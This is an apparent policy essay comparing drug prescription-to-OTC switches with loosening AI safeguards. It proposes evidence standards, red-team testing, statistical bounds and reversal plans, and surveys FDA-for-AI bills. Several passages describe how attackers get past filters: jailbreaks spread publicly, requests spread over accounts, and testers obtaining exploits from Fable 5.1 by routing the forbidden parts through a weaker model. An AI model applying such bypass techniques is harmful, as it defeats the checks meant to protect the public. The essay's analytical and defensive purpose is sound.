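Experience under a restriction can also be a poor guide to what happens once the restriction is lifted. Doctors had chosen the women who took norgestrel on prescription, but in the trial of Opill, most women with unexplained bleeding thought the pill was okay for them. The vetted companies in Project Glasswing differed just as much from the public that later got Fable 5.

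Drug regulators and AI developers can both loosen a restriction in part. The FDA allowed the oxybutynin patch to be sold without a prescription, but only for women, and Anthropic let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code but not write exploits.

After restrictions on a drug or an AI capability are relaxed, users decide alone, and they often make mistakes that the information in front of them could have prevented. Shoppers misjudged whether lovastatin suited them even though the criteria were printed on the box. Participants in the Oxford trial failed to reach a relevant diagnosis even when the chatbot had mentioned one.

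These similarities are close enough for developers to borrow drug regulators' basic method, which is to identify what users will now have to judge for themselves and test how well similar people make those judgments. The differences affect how much evidence a developer needs and what kind.

### Users who attack the safeguard

Most buyers who misuse a nonprescription drug have overlooked a warning or misjudged their own health. The rate of these mistakes in a representative sample should roughly match the rate among other buyers. Some AI users, however, want the forbidden answer and search for the safeguard's weakest point. A drug buyer's mistake doesn't spread to other buyers, but one of these users may publish a working jailbreak for thousands of less skilled people to copy.

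A developer therefore needs evidence from skilled testers with the time, tools and money that real attackers would have. A low failure rate among ordinary users can't replace this evidence.

Drug regulators face deliberate misuse too. Australians dependent on codeine went from pharmacy to pharmacy to get around the limit on pack size, much as an attacker might spread requests over several accounts. Since 2006, Americans have had to show identification and sign a logbook to buy pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people can turn into methamphetamine. The FDA's main defence is to keep drugs with a high potential for abuse on prescription, but a patient can still sell the tablets. Vetted access to an AI model has the same weakness, because an approved user can pass on what the model produces.

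Attackers also matter for only some restrictions on AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain wants a correct answer, so the main danger is an accidental error, and studies like those for statins are well suited to measuring that risk. Age limits are a mixed case because some teenagers will try to get around them.

### A fixed pill and a changing model

Trials from before 1973 still supported Opill in 2023 because its hormone had not changed. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls a drug "a fixed object", unlike many AI systems. Developers update their models' weights almost weekly, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

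Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that a regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of patients only if they all took much the same product. Anthropic changed Fable's filters in July, August and September 2026, so three months of incident reports would have covered three different products.

For this reason, developers need more evidence from quick tests that they repeat after each change. A good result can go out of date with the next model, as OpenAI found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm.

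A developer chooses when to change a hosted model and could leave it alone during a trial, so the contrast with drugs is less sharp than it looks. The FDA already requires something similar of drug companies when it approves an additional condition for nonprescription use. The circumstances in which people use a drug also change, even when the drug doesn't. Far more Americans are obese now than when researchers first tested norgestrel, and guidelines on who should take a statin have changed since the TACTiC trial.

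*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on a workshop about medical AI, accepts the drug comparison as a rough guide. It warns that updates and retraining may change an AI system, but maintains that researchers can still measure the system's effects. The ability to update an AI system can also be an advantage. Anthropic trained a new filter against Amazon's bypass in less than three weeks, while Merck took more than two years to return to the FDA's advisers with a better label for lovastatin.

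### Danger that depends on rival tools

The heart risk from a dose of diclofenac does not depend on which other drugs are available, but a model's uplift shrinks as rival tools improve. Daiwa Institute of Research's *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (2026) predicts that the future of restricted access will depend partly on how soon equally good models become widespread.

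This can justify loosening an old restriction on less evidence, as when Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. But the developer has to compare its model with tools attackers can get, and repeat the comparison when those tools change.

A model's uplift can shrink while the world becomes less safe. Suppose 1,000 people try to break into company networks. Four would succeed with existing tools and ten with an unfiltered model, so removing the filter would add six successful attacks. A year later, rival tools let nine succeed, so removing the filter would add only one, even though more than twice as many attacks now succeed with the filter in place.

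A model's answers can become more dangerous as other tools improve. Trajectory Labs' testers got working exploits with Fable 5.1 by using a weaker model for the forbidden parts. As weaker models get better at those parts, the stronger model's permitted help becomes more useful to an attacker.

Drug regulators also consider alternatives, such as ibuprofen instead of diclofenac or condoms instead of Opill, but mainly when they weigh benefits. With AI, a good alternative reduces both the benefit and the added harm of loosening a restriction, so a developer has to estimate which it reduces more.

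### Years of earlier use

American doctors could prescribe norgestrel for 32 years before its manufacturer stopped selling it, and Plan B had been sold by prescription for four years when its maker first applied to sell it without one. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after it gave vetted companies access to Mythos Preview, a different model. With such a short record of restricted use, a developer should collect more evidence before loosening a restriction, or loosen it in smaller steps.

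Two months is less limiting than it sounds, because a popular chatbot has so many users that even an uncommon problem could affect thousands of people within days. But some harms take time to develop however many people use the product. In Australia, misuse of codeine with ibuprofen took about three years to become apparent. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could take just as long.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay against government approval of models, points out that a model often lasts only 10 to 15 months. If a developer had to watch each model for several years, it would never loosen any restrictions. This is a good argument against waiting that long, but experience with one model can carry over to the next. If three similar models have answered basic virology questions without trouble, their developer has a longer record on those questions than on any one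 of the models. The FDA reasons similarly when it asks for less data on a second hay fever drug than on the first drug for a new condition.

The developer could also loosen the restriction now and promise to study the effects, but drug companies have a poor record of keeping such promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research on those drugs. A developer that answers to no regulator has even less reason to finish the research.

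### Harm to people who made no choice

A woman with a history of breast cancer who buys Opill mostly endangers herself. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers or to make a virus, the victims never agreed to the risk, and one attack could do more damage than years of ordinary mistakes.

Harm of this kind is very hard to detect through surveillance. Suppose a drug seriously injures one buyer in 10,000. Among a million buyers there would be 100 cases, and even if doctors reported only 5% of them, the regulator would get five reports. Now suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its loosened filter is dangerous, meaning that it would lead to a mass-casualty attack about once in 20 years. The chance of a year without an attack would then be

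e^(−1/20) ≈ 95%

After a quiet year, the developer should lower its estimate only from 20% to about 19%.

A developer therefore needs more evidence and a different kind. Before it loosens the restriction, it has to look for the worst that a determined person could do with the capability. Such tests depend on what the testers can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell note that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Drug regulators have an easier job because they know from long experience to look for damage to organs such as the liver.

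Some drugs also harm people who never took them. Careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect others, and American pharmacies sell antibiotic tablets only on prescription. Carpenter and Ezell warn against imposing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine a catastrophe, which would rule out almost any loosening. The possibility of catastrophe is a good reason to filter information about dangerous viruses but a very weak one to ban erotica.

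The comparison with drugs may fit less well as models improve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares current AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, but expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials. If they do, the evidence used to move a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale would be far too weak to justify relaxing restrictions on them.

### Who makes the decision

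A company needs the FDA's permission to switch a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale, while an AI developer usually decides for itself whether to relax a restriction. This doesn't change how many people a trial needs, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the result. Outsiders have to be able to check the evidence, so the developer has to publish its targets beforehand and have the tests done by people it can't overrule.

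The FDA has power over drug companies partly because they keep needing its approval. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so a company that misleads the agency about one drug risks future approvals. The AI Now Institute observes that doctors and insurers provide a further check because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved. Few people stand between an AI developer and its users in this way.

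Regulators can also make bad decisions. Political appointees kept an age limit on Plan B against the advice of the FDA's scientists, and officials forced Fable 5 offline without publishing a standard for its return. Toh and Jain acknowledge that developers who set their own access rules can act quickly, although no independent party verifies their decisions.

The essay against an FDA for AI adds that the agency is too cautious, because people blame it for a harmful drug but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a good one. If that is right, it is a reason to avoid copying the FDA's habits. But developers mostly have the opposite incentives, since they can earn money by loosening a restriction, so the argument doesn't justify trusting them.

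### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Most of the public debate is about whether companies should need approval to release a new model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on the FDA's methods to propose closer oversight of the large models that other products depend on. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said the government was studying a process to release models only after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

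The technology industry and others in the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order Trump signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). By July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's help, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Finra is the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

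The FDA comparison still has prominent supporters. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for FDA-style approval in October. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but his main model is aircraft certification. He considers drug approval, which typically takes seven or eight years, too slow for the medicines that AI may soon help invent.

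Critics mainly object that requiring approval would delay AI models. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and cites estimates that delays to drugs of this type cause thousands of deaths a year. The essay argues that delaying an AI model could have wider effects than delaying a drug for one disease, because it could hold back the whole economy. It also argues that approval would favour large companies with many lawyers, and would conflict with free speech because models produce text.

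*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that an approval process could include enough legal safeguards to protect developers even if the constitution treats a model's output as speech. It also predicts that an AI regulator would be more flexible than earlier ones. That flexibility may be hard to achieve. The FDA tried to make switches more flexible by creating the additional condition for nonprescription use, which had produced no approvals by late July 2026.

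Others doubt that a model is the right thing to approve. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods suit particular applications best, because a regulator can define what it means for a medical chatbot to work but can't list every possible harm from a general-purpose model.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval but found the government's handling of Fable 5 worse in some respects. Nobody outside the government knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. A formal process would at least have given Anthropic reasons it could contest.

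Several of these objections are weaker when a developer is deciding whether to loosen a restriction on a model that people already use. A delay does less harm because patients can still get a drug on prescription while the FDA considers allowing it over the counter, just as Fable 5's users had the rest of the model while the strict biology filter stayed in place. The decision also concerns one kind of request, such as questions about blood tests, which makes the benefits and harms much easier to define. But slowness and political pressure are as dangerous here as in the approval of new products. Plan B, for example, went on sale without an age limit ten years after the first application to sell it over the counter.

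## What a developer should show before loosening a restriction

The FDA publishes guidance on what it wants to see from drug companies before a drug can be sold without a prescription, so anyone can read and criticize it. AI developers have no shared equivalent for relaxing a restriction. The standard below is a proposal based on what happened when drugs moved to over-the-counter sale and when AI restrictions were loosened. No regulator or developer has adopted it, and people who accept its outline may still dispute the numbers.

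### The harm, the cost and the targets

A developer should start by stating which harm the restriction prevents and whom it protects. This is easy to get wrong. Merck had good evidence that lovastatin was safe, but the FDA's advisers doubted that shoppers could tell whether they needed it. OpenAI proposed an age check for erotica in ChatGPT, although it had restricted ChatGPT to protect people in poor mental health.

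The developer should then work out how much the restriction harms legitimate users. An average over all users hides groups such as virologists, whose questions Fable 5's filter nearly always blocked, so the developer should count blocked harmless requests separately for the main groups who send them. It should also ask some of those people what they did instead, because a blocked nurse may have spent five minutes finding the answer in a textbook, or may have guessed and possibly harmed a patient.

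Before collecting any data, the developer should publish a target for each result. It may still loosen the restriction after missing a target. The FDA approved naloxone and Opill even though participants missed several targets, but everyone could see the exception and judge the FDA's reasons for it. When a developer announces only that a filter now blocks 85% fewer requests, outsiders can't tell whether it set a target beforehand or met it.

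### Evidence for each kind of restriction

| Evidence | Topic filter | Vetted access | Age limit | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Dangerous help, or bad advice that users follow | Misuse by people who pass the check or steal an account | Harm to users too young for the content | Any misuse possible once someone removes the safeguards |
| Cost to legitimate users | Harmless requests blocked, by type of user | Qualified people rejected or kept waiting | Adults treated as minors, and teenagers refused help they could use safely | Lost research, privacy and independence from suppliers |
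| Trial with real users | Model with the filter against model without it, on safe tasks | A small first group, closely watched | People of the ages that would gain access | A hosted version first |
| Outside attackers | The same testers attack the old and new filters | Testers apply with false credentials and try to take over accounts | Testers try to pass as adults | Experts retrain the model to be as dangerous as they can make it |
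| Errors to count | Harmless requests blocked, harmful ones missed | Suitable applicants rejected, unsuitable ones admitted | Adults taken for minors, minors taken for adults | None, because users can remove any filter |
| Uplift compared with | The fallback model and rival tools | The public version of the model | What minors can already reach | The best weights already published |

Before loosening a topic filter, the developer has to decide whether the main danger is mistakes or malice. To let a chatbot suggest diagnoses, it mostly needs a randomised trial like Oxford's, and attacks on the filter hardly matter. To unblock exploit writing, it mostly needs to test the filter against attacks and measure uplift. In both cases, it should compare people using the model with and without the filter, which the Oxford and Active Site trials didn't do. When the filter blocks a request in the trial,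 the user should get the fallback model, as they would in practice.

Before a developer opens vetted access to a new kind of user, it should admit a few and read a sample of their requests. If it admits 100 security testers and finds no misuse in three months, the true share of abusers could still be about 3%, or 30 of the next 1,000. That rate might be acceptable for malware analysis but not for practice attacks on power grids. The developer can check for misuse only in accounts whose data it keeps, so it shouldn't exempt the new group from data retention during the trial.

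To relax an age limit, a developer needs evidence about the ages that would gain access, roughly in proportion to how many people of each age would use the product. Sebelius's demand for data on 11-year-olds was out of proportion, because hardly any of them would have bought Plan B. Adults can't reliably imitate how teenagers use their accounts, so the people who try to fool age prediction in tests need to include teenagers, with their parents' consent.

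Publishing a model's weights requires the most evidence, because the developer can't recall them. The tests should leave a wide margin for improvements others will make later, given how much Moonshot's own further training improved Kimi K3's hacking ability within about three months.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer loosens a filter on questions about hacking. It draws 3,000 harmful requests at random from all those that users send and runs them through the new filter, and none gets through. If m is the true share of harmful requests that the filter misses, the chance of a clean result is (1 − m)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

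(1 − m)^3000 = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

This is the same 3/n bound as for Fable 5's private bug bounty. Statisticians call it the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3.

If people send 10 million such requests, a miss rate of 0.1% could still let up to 10,000 through. To bring that figure down to 100, the developer would need 300,000 tests without a failure. If three of the 3,000 test requests had got through, the upper bound on the miss rate would have been about 0.26%, or 26,000 requests in 10 million.

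It is hard to draw a random sample of harmful requests. The harmful requests a developer has on file are mostly those its old filter blocked, so they leave out the ones it missed. Sampling from all requests would include both, but if 100 in every million are harmful, staff would have to check about 30 million requests to find 3,000 harmful ones.

A method that takes less work is to run the new filter alongside the old one while only the old one blocks requests. Staff then read only requests that the old filter blocked and the new one would have allowed. Suppose there are 8,500 of these a day, and staff read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without finding a harmful one. They can then be about 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the newly allowed requests are harmful, or eight or nine a day. This measures how many more harmful requests the change would let through, which is what the developer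 needs to know for this decision, but not the new filter's overall miss rate.

Whether eight or nine a day is acceptable depends on the stakes. Let b be the cost of blocking one harmless request, h the average harm from answering a harmful one, and q the share of newly allowed requests that are harmful. Loosening the filter does more good than harm if

(1 − q) × b > q × h

After n readings without a harmful request, q could be as high as 3/n. To be confident that the change is worthwhile, the developer therefore needs a sample of roughly

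n = 3 × h/b

If a block wastes a dollar's worth of a user's time and a harmful answer does $1,000 of damage on average, the developer needs to read about 3,000 answers. If a harmful answer does $1 million of damage, it needs to read about 3 million. For help with biological weapons, no feasible sample would be large enough, so a developer can't justify loosening that filter with error rates alone. It would also have to show that the newly allowed answers help an attacker very little, which would lower the average damage from a harmful answer.

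### Attackers who adapt

The bound of 0.1% holds only if future requests resemble the ones in the sample. Attackers look for whatever the filter misses, and once one of them finds it, others copy it. If 1% of the 10 million harmful requests used a new jailbreak that works half the time, 50,000 would get through, five times the maximum implied by the bound. The sample could not have included a jailbreak invented after it was taken. Even if one harmful request in 10,000 had already used the jailbreak, a random sample of 3,000 would have missed it about 74% of the time.

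The developer should also pay outside attackers to try to break both the old filter and the new one, with equal time for each. Half of the testers should start with the old filter and half with the new one, because what they learn on one will help them with the other. The developer should measure how many hours they need to get real help with an attack, and how many kinds of attack their method then works for. Experts might need 40 hours to break the old filter and only four to break the new one, a difference that 100,000 random tests without a failure might not reveal. The testers should be free to automate their attempts and rewind conversations, which participants in the public test of Fable 5's safeguards couldn't do.

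In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access that testers can have to a model. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. With grey-box access, they also see some of what happens inside the model. With white-box access, they see everything and can retrain the model. They suggest that black-box access might suit a minor update, and white-box access a release that depends on the test results.

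A loosened filter fits both descriptions, because the model hasn't changed but the decision depends on the tests. The second description should count for more. Testers don't need the model's weights to attack a filter, but seeing the classifier's score for each request would help them a great deal, because it shows how close they came. Charnock and colleagues point out that such details would also help real attackers if they leaked.

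Testers also need time. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The longest evaluations in the paper's classification last more than 20 working days. If a filter has been in place for months, loosening it is hardly urgent, so the developer has little excuse for rushing the tests.

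Some testers will succeed. To find out how much that matters, the developer should have a second group attempt the same attacks with only the tools that were already available. Anthropic didn't report doing this for Fable 5.1.

### The reversal plan

Even good tests will miss something, so the developer should publish a reversal plan before it loosens the restriction. The table is an example of such a plan for a developer that has unblocked basic questions about attacks on computer networks.

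| What the developer watches | Trigger | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 newly allowed requests a week, chosen at random | Four or more are harmful | Return to the old filter | One day |
| Reports of jailbreaks | One credible report | Block more requests on that topic while outsiders measure the uplift | One day |
| Misuse | One confirmed attack with serious damage | Send all requests on the topic to a weaker model | One hour |
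| New versions of the model | Any new version | Use the old filter until the developer has repeated its tests | Before launch |

The developer has to calculate the first trigger. Suppose it can accept one harmful request in 3,000 but not nine. Counts of such rare events roughly follow a Poisson distribution. With a trigger of four, staff would reach it in about 2% of weeks at the acceptable rate, or about one false alarm a year, and in about 98% of weeks at the unacceptable rate. A trigger of two would catch slightly more real problems but raise a false alarm in about a quarter of ordinary weeks.

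Reading 3,000 requests at a minute each takes about 50 hours, which a large developer can easily manage. One false alarm a year is tolerable too, because users lose little if the old filter comes back for a few days.

The first response to a trigger should be automatic or decided by a named person whose pay doesn't depend on how much people use the product. Senior executives could end the resulting restriction early, but only if they published their reasons.

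The technical means of reversal are the easier part. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Anthropic already had this ability when it took Fable 5 offline, but it lacked an agreement about when to use it. The bill's mention of throttling is still useful, since a developer that can only shut a model down will hesitate to act on weak evidence.

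An old filter may also no longer work properly if the developer restores it after updating the model. Part of Fable 5's filter, for example, was specific to that model. One solution is to leave 5% of users, chosen at random, on the old filter from the start. This would keep the filter in working order and give the developer a comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect, because a determined attacker could open several accounts until one had the looser filter.

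How much notice users should get depends on who a sudden change would hurt. Australian pharmacies stocked up on codeine when they heard that it would again require a prescription, and attackers could use the last days before a hacking filter returned in the same way. The developer should therefore announce such a filter only when it takes effect, explain which topics it covers, and let professionals apply for vetted access. A sudden change could hurt people who depend emotionally on a chatbot, as it could people who depended on codeine, so they should get a few weeks' warning before its behaviour changes unless the danger is acute.

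Finally, the plan needs a review date, perhaps three months after the change, when the developer publishes its results and compares them with the original targets. If the developer misses the date, the old filter should return automatically. Drug companies have left many promised studies unfinished, and an automatic penalty would make developers less likely to do the same. The government could also make the plan a condition of approving a model. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator issue "instructions for continued safety" with each approved model, listing the safety and security measures its developer must maintain after release.

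### The burden of proof

When evidence is inconclusive, as it often is, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. The economist Sam Peltzman has suggested reversing the burden of proof for moving drugs off prescription. Jeffrey Singer, a surgeon and senior fellow at the Cato Institute, describes the idea in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The FDA wants to make many popular prescription drugs OTC*. A drug would qualify for nonprescription sale by default if large numbers of people had taken it for years and its safety record was comparable to that of established nonprescription drugs such as ibuprofen. The FDA would have to justify keeping it on prescription.

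The suggestion addresses a weakness in the present system. A restriction can outlast its reasons because nobody with the power to remove it has an interest in doing so. Singer gives the example of asthma inhalers. Americans can buy Primatene Mist without a prescription, although it can stimulate the heart and raise blood pressure. They need a prescription for albuterol, which acts more specifically on the airways and has fewer effects elsewhere in the body. The FDA might struggle to defend that difference if it had to.

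But a good safety record under prescription comes from patients whom doctors chose. Statins would probably pass Peltzman's test, yet most of the people who considered lovastatin in Merck's last study were unsuitable for it. Doctors also worried that patients using metaproterenol might put off going to hospital, and albuterol's record under prescription wouldn't settle the same worry about albuterol.

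*Certified Safe* instead puts the burden of proof on the company. A company couldn't release a powerful model until a regulator had approved it based on experiments showing it was safe. The regulator would list its requirements, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. This protects the public when a company is too optimistic about its model's safety. *Certified Safe* also concedes that writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments are major challenges. If nobody can design an experiment that would prove a model safe, the company can never release it under this rule, however useful it is.

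Peltzman's rule suits AI restrictions where the possible harm is limited and falls mostly on the user, the developer can quickly restore the restriction, and similar tools have long been available without causing much trouble. Filters on basic medical questions and erotic short stories are good candidates. The block on using Fable 5 to search source code for flaws was another, since Anthropic already let anyone do this with Opus 5. The developer should have to publish a justification for such restrictions every year or drop them.

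The stricter rule suits capabilities that could kill many people in one incident, and releasing the weights of any model that might have them. In these cases, the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in the decision, and a year without an incident is only weak evidence of safety.

Under vetted access, a developer should have to show that admitting a new kind of user is safe. Once it has published its criteria, it should also have to justify turning away anyone who meets them.

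Peltzman's test is also hard to apply to AI in practice. A drug builds up a record while doctors prescribe it, but if a filter has blocked a topic for everyone since launch, there is no record of safe use. The developer has to create one, for example by giving access to a small vetted group.

### Who should judge the evidence

At present, developers mostly judge their own evidence. The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require before release. These mainly cover new models, but they can also cover changes to old ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a new assessment if a change, such as releasing a model's weights or letting users retrain it, made the earlier assessment out of date.

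The same version allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirmed that the risks had changed and publicly announced the adjustment. Requiring a public announcement is sensible. But the rule let OpenAI relax its requirements because another company had been careless, and OpenAI itself decided whether the conditions were met.

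An outside judge could be a government body or a private firm. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which comments on a plan for private assessors, notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. But it warns that a requirement to pass CAISI's tests is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

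Reviewing loosened restrictions would add a lot to that workload if other developers change their filters as often as Anthropic changed Fable's. A government body could concentrate on weapons, serious hacking and published weights, and leave other filters to private testers whose work it checks. Those testers should not depend on the developer for their next contract. The government could assign them to developers, so that testers gain nothing from being lenient.

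Private auditing may begin before any law requires it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Do the bills in Congress cover loosening?

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that were before Congress, or about to be, in early December. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

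| Bill | Who would test | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent private organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent private organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models that meet government standards before internal or outside use |

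The FRONTIER Act, at least in its original version, comes closest to covering loosened restrictions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of that version, which they introduced on 23 July. Lori Trahan, one of the Democrats, has since proposed a revision that no Republican has formally joined.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report on a new model, or a "substantial modification" of an old one, no later than the day of deployment. The report would include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. A substantial modification is a significant change to a model's deployment, where the change makes a new risk assessment necessary. The examples are releasing weights, adding a feature, and giving users a new way to retrain the model.

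Publishing weights is therefore clearly covered. Loosening a filter changes how a developer deploys a model, so it could count too, but the definition doesn't mention it. The regulator would have 180 days after the law passed to set criteria for such changes (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Each large developer would also describe its own process for deciding whether a change was substantial. A company that thought its new filter was as strong as the old one could conclude that it had nothing to report.

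A second rule in the July text would require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days if it significantly changed how it manages catastrophic risk under its safety framework. The developer could publish after the change took effect, so the rule would inform the public but not block the change.

The text would also let a developer remove sensitive details from a public report if it explained why and gave the regulator the full version. Anthropic could have done this with its biology filter's miss rate if it thought the figure was too dangerous to publish. The text's definition of catastrophic risk excludes some information, but only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer couldn't use this exclusion to dismiss a danger just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, by contrast,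 does take rival models into account.

The July text would do less to help restore a restriction after it had been loosened. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that hadn't yet hurt anyone wouldn't count, so Amazon's discovery in June probably wouldn't have qualified.

Critics also doubt whether anyone would enforce such rules well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". It adds that the office could raise the law's computing-power threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models below that threshold, the law would not cover them.

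The SAFE AI Act is stricter, but its sponsors describe it mainly as a law about release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, argues that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs stresses emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Those powers would begin almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to begin. Evaluators working inside a company would be well placed to hear about a planned change to a filter, but neither the announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a duty to consult them about it.

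Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, a developer would need permission to weaken a model's safeguards only if the government's approval covered them. If it covered only the model, the developer could pass the tests with a strict filter and relax it the following week. The FDA closed this gap for drugs by requiring companies to operate any "additional condition for nonprescription use" exactly as approved. *Certified Safe* proposes something similar for AI, in which each approved model would come with a card stating the legal conditions of its deployment.

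Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. If so, the draft would shift the burden of proof to the government for the capabilities where the government is least suited to bear it.

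Congress could close most of the gap by adding one example to the FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification, namely weakening any safeguard that an earlier risk assessment relied on. The developer would then have to publish its evidence by the day of the change. The requirement would still not cover restrictions on medical advice or erotica, or most age limits, because the July text limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For those restrictions, outsiders would still depend on what the developer chose to publish.
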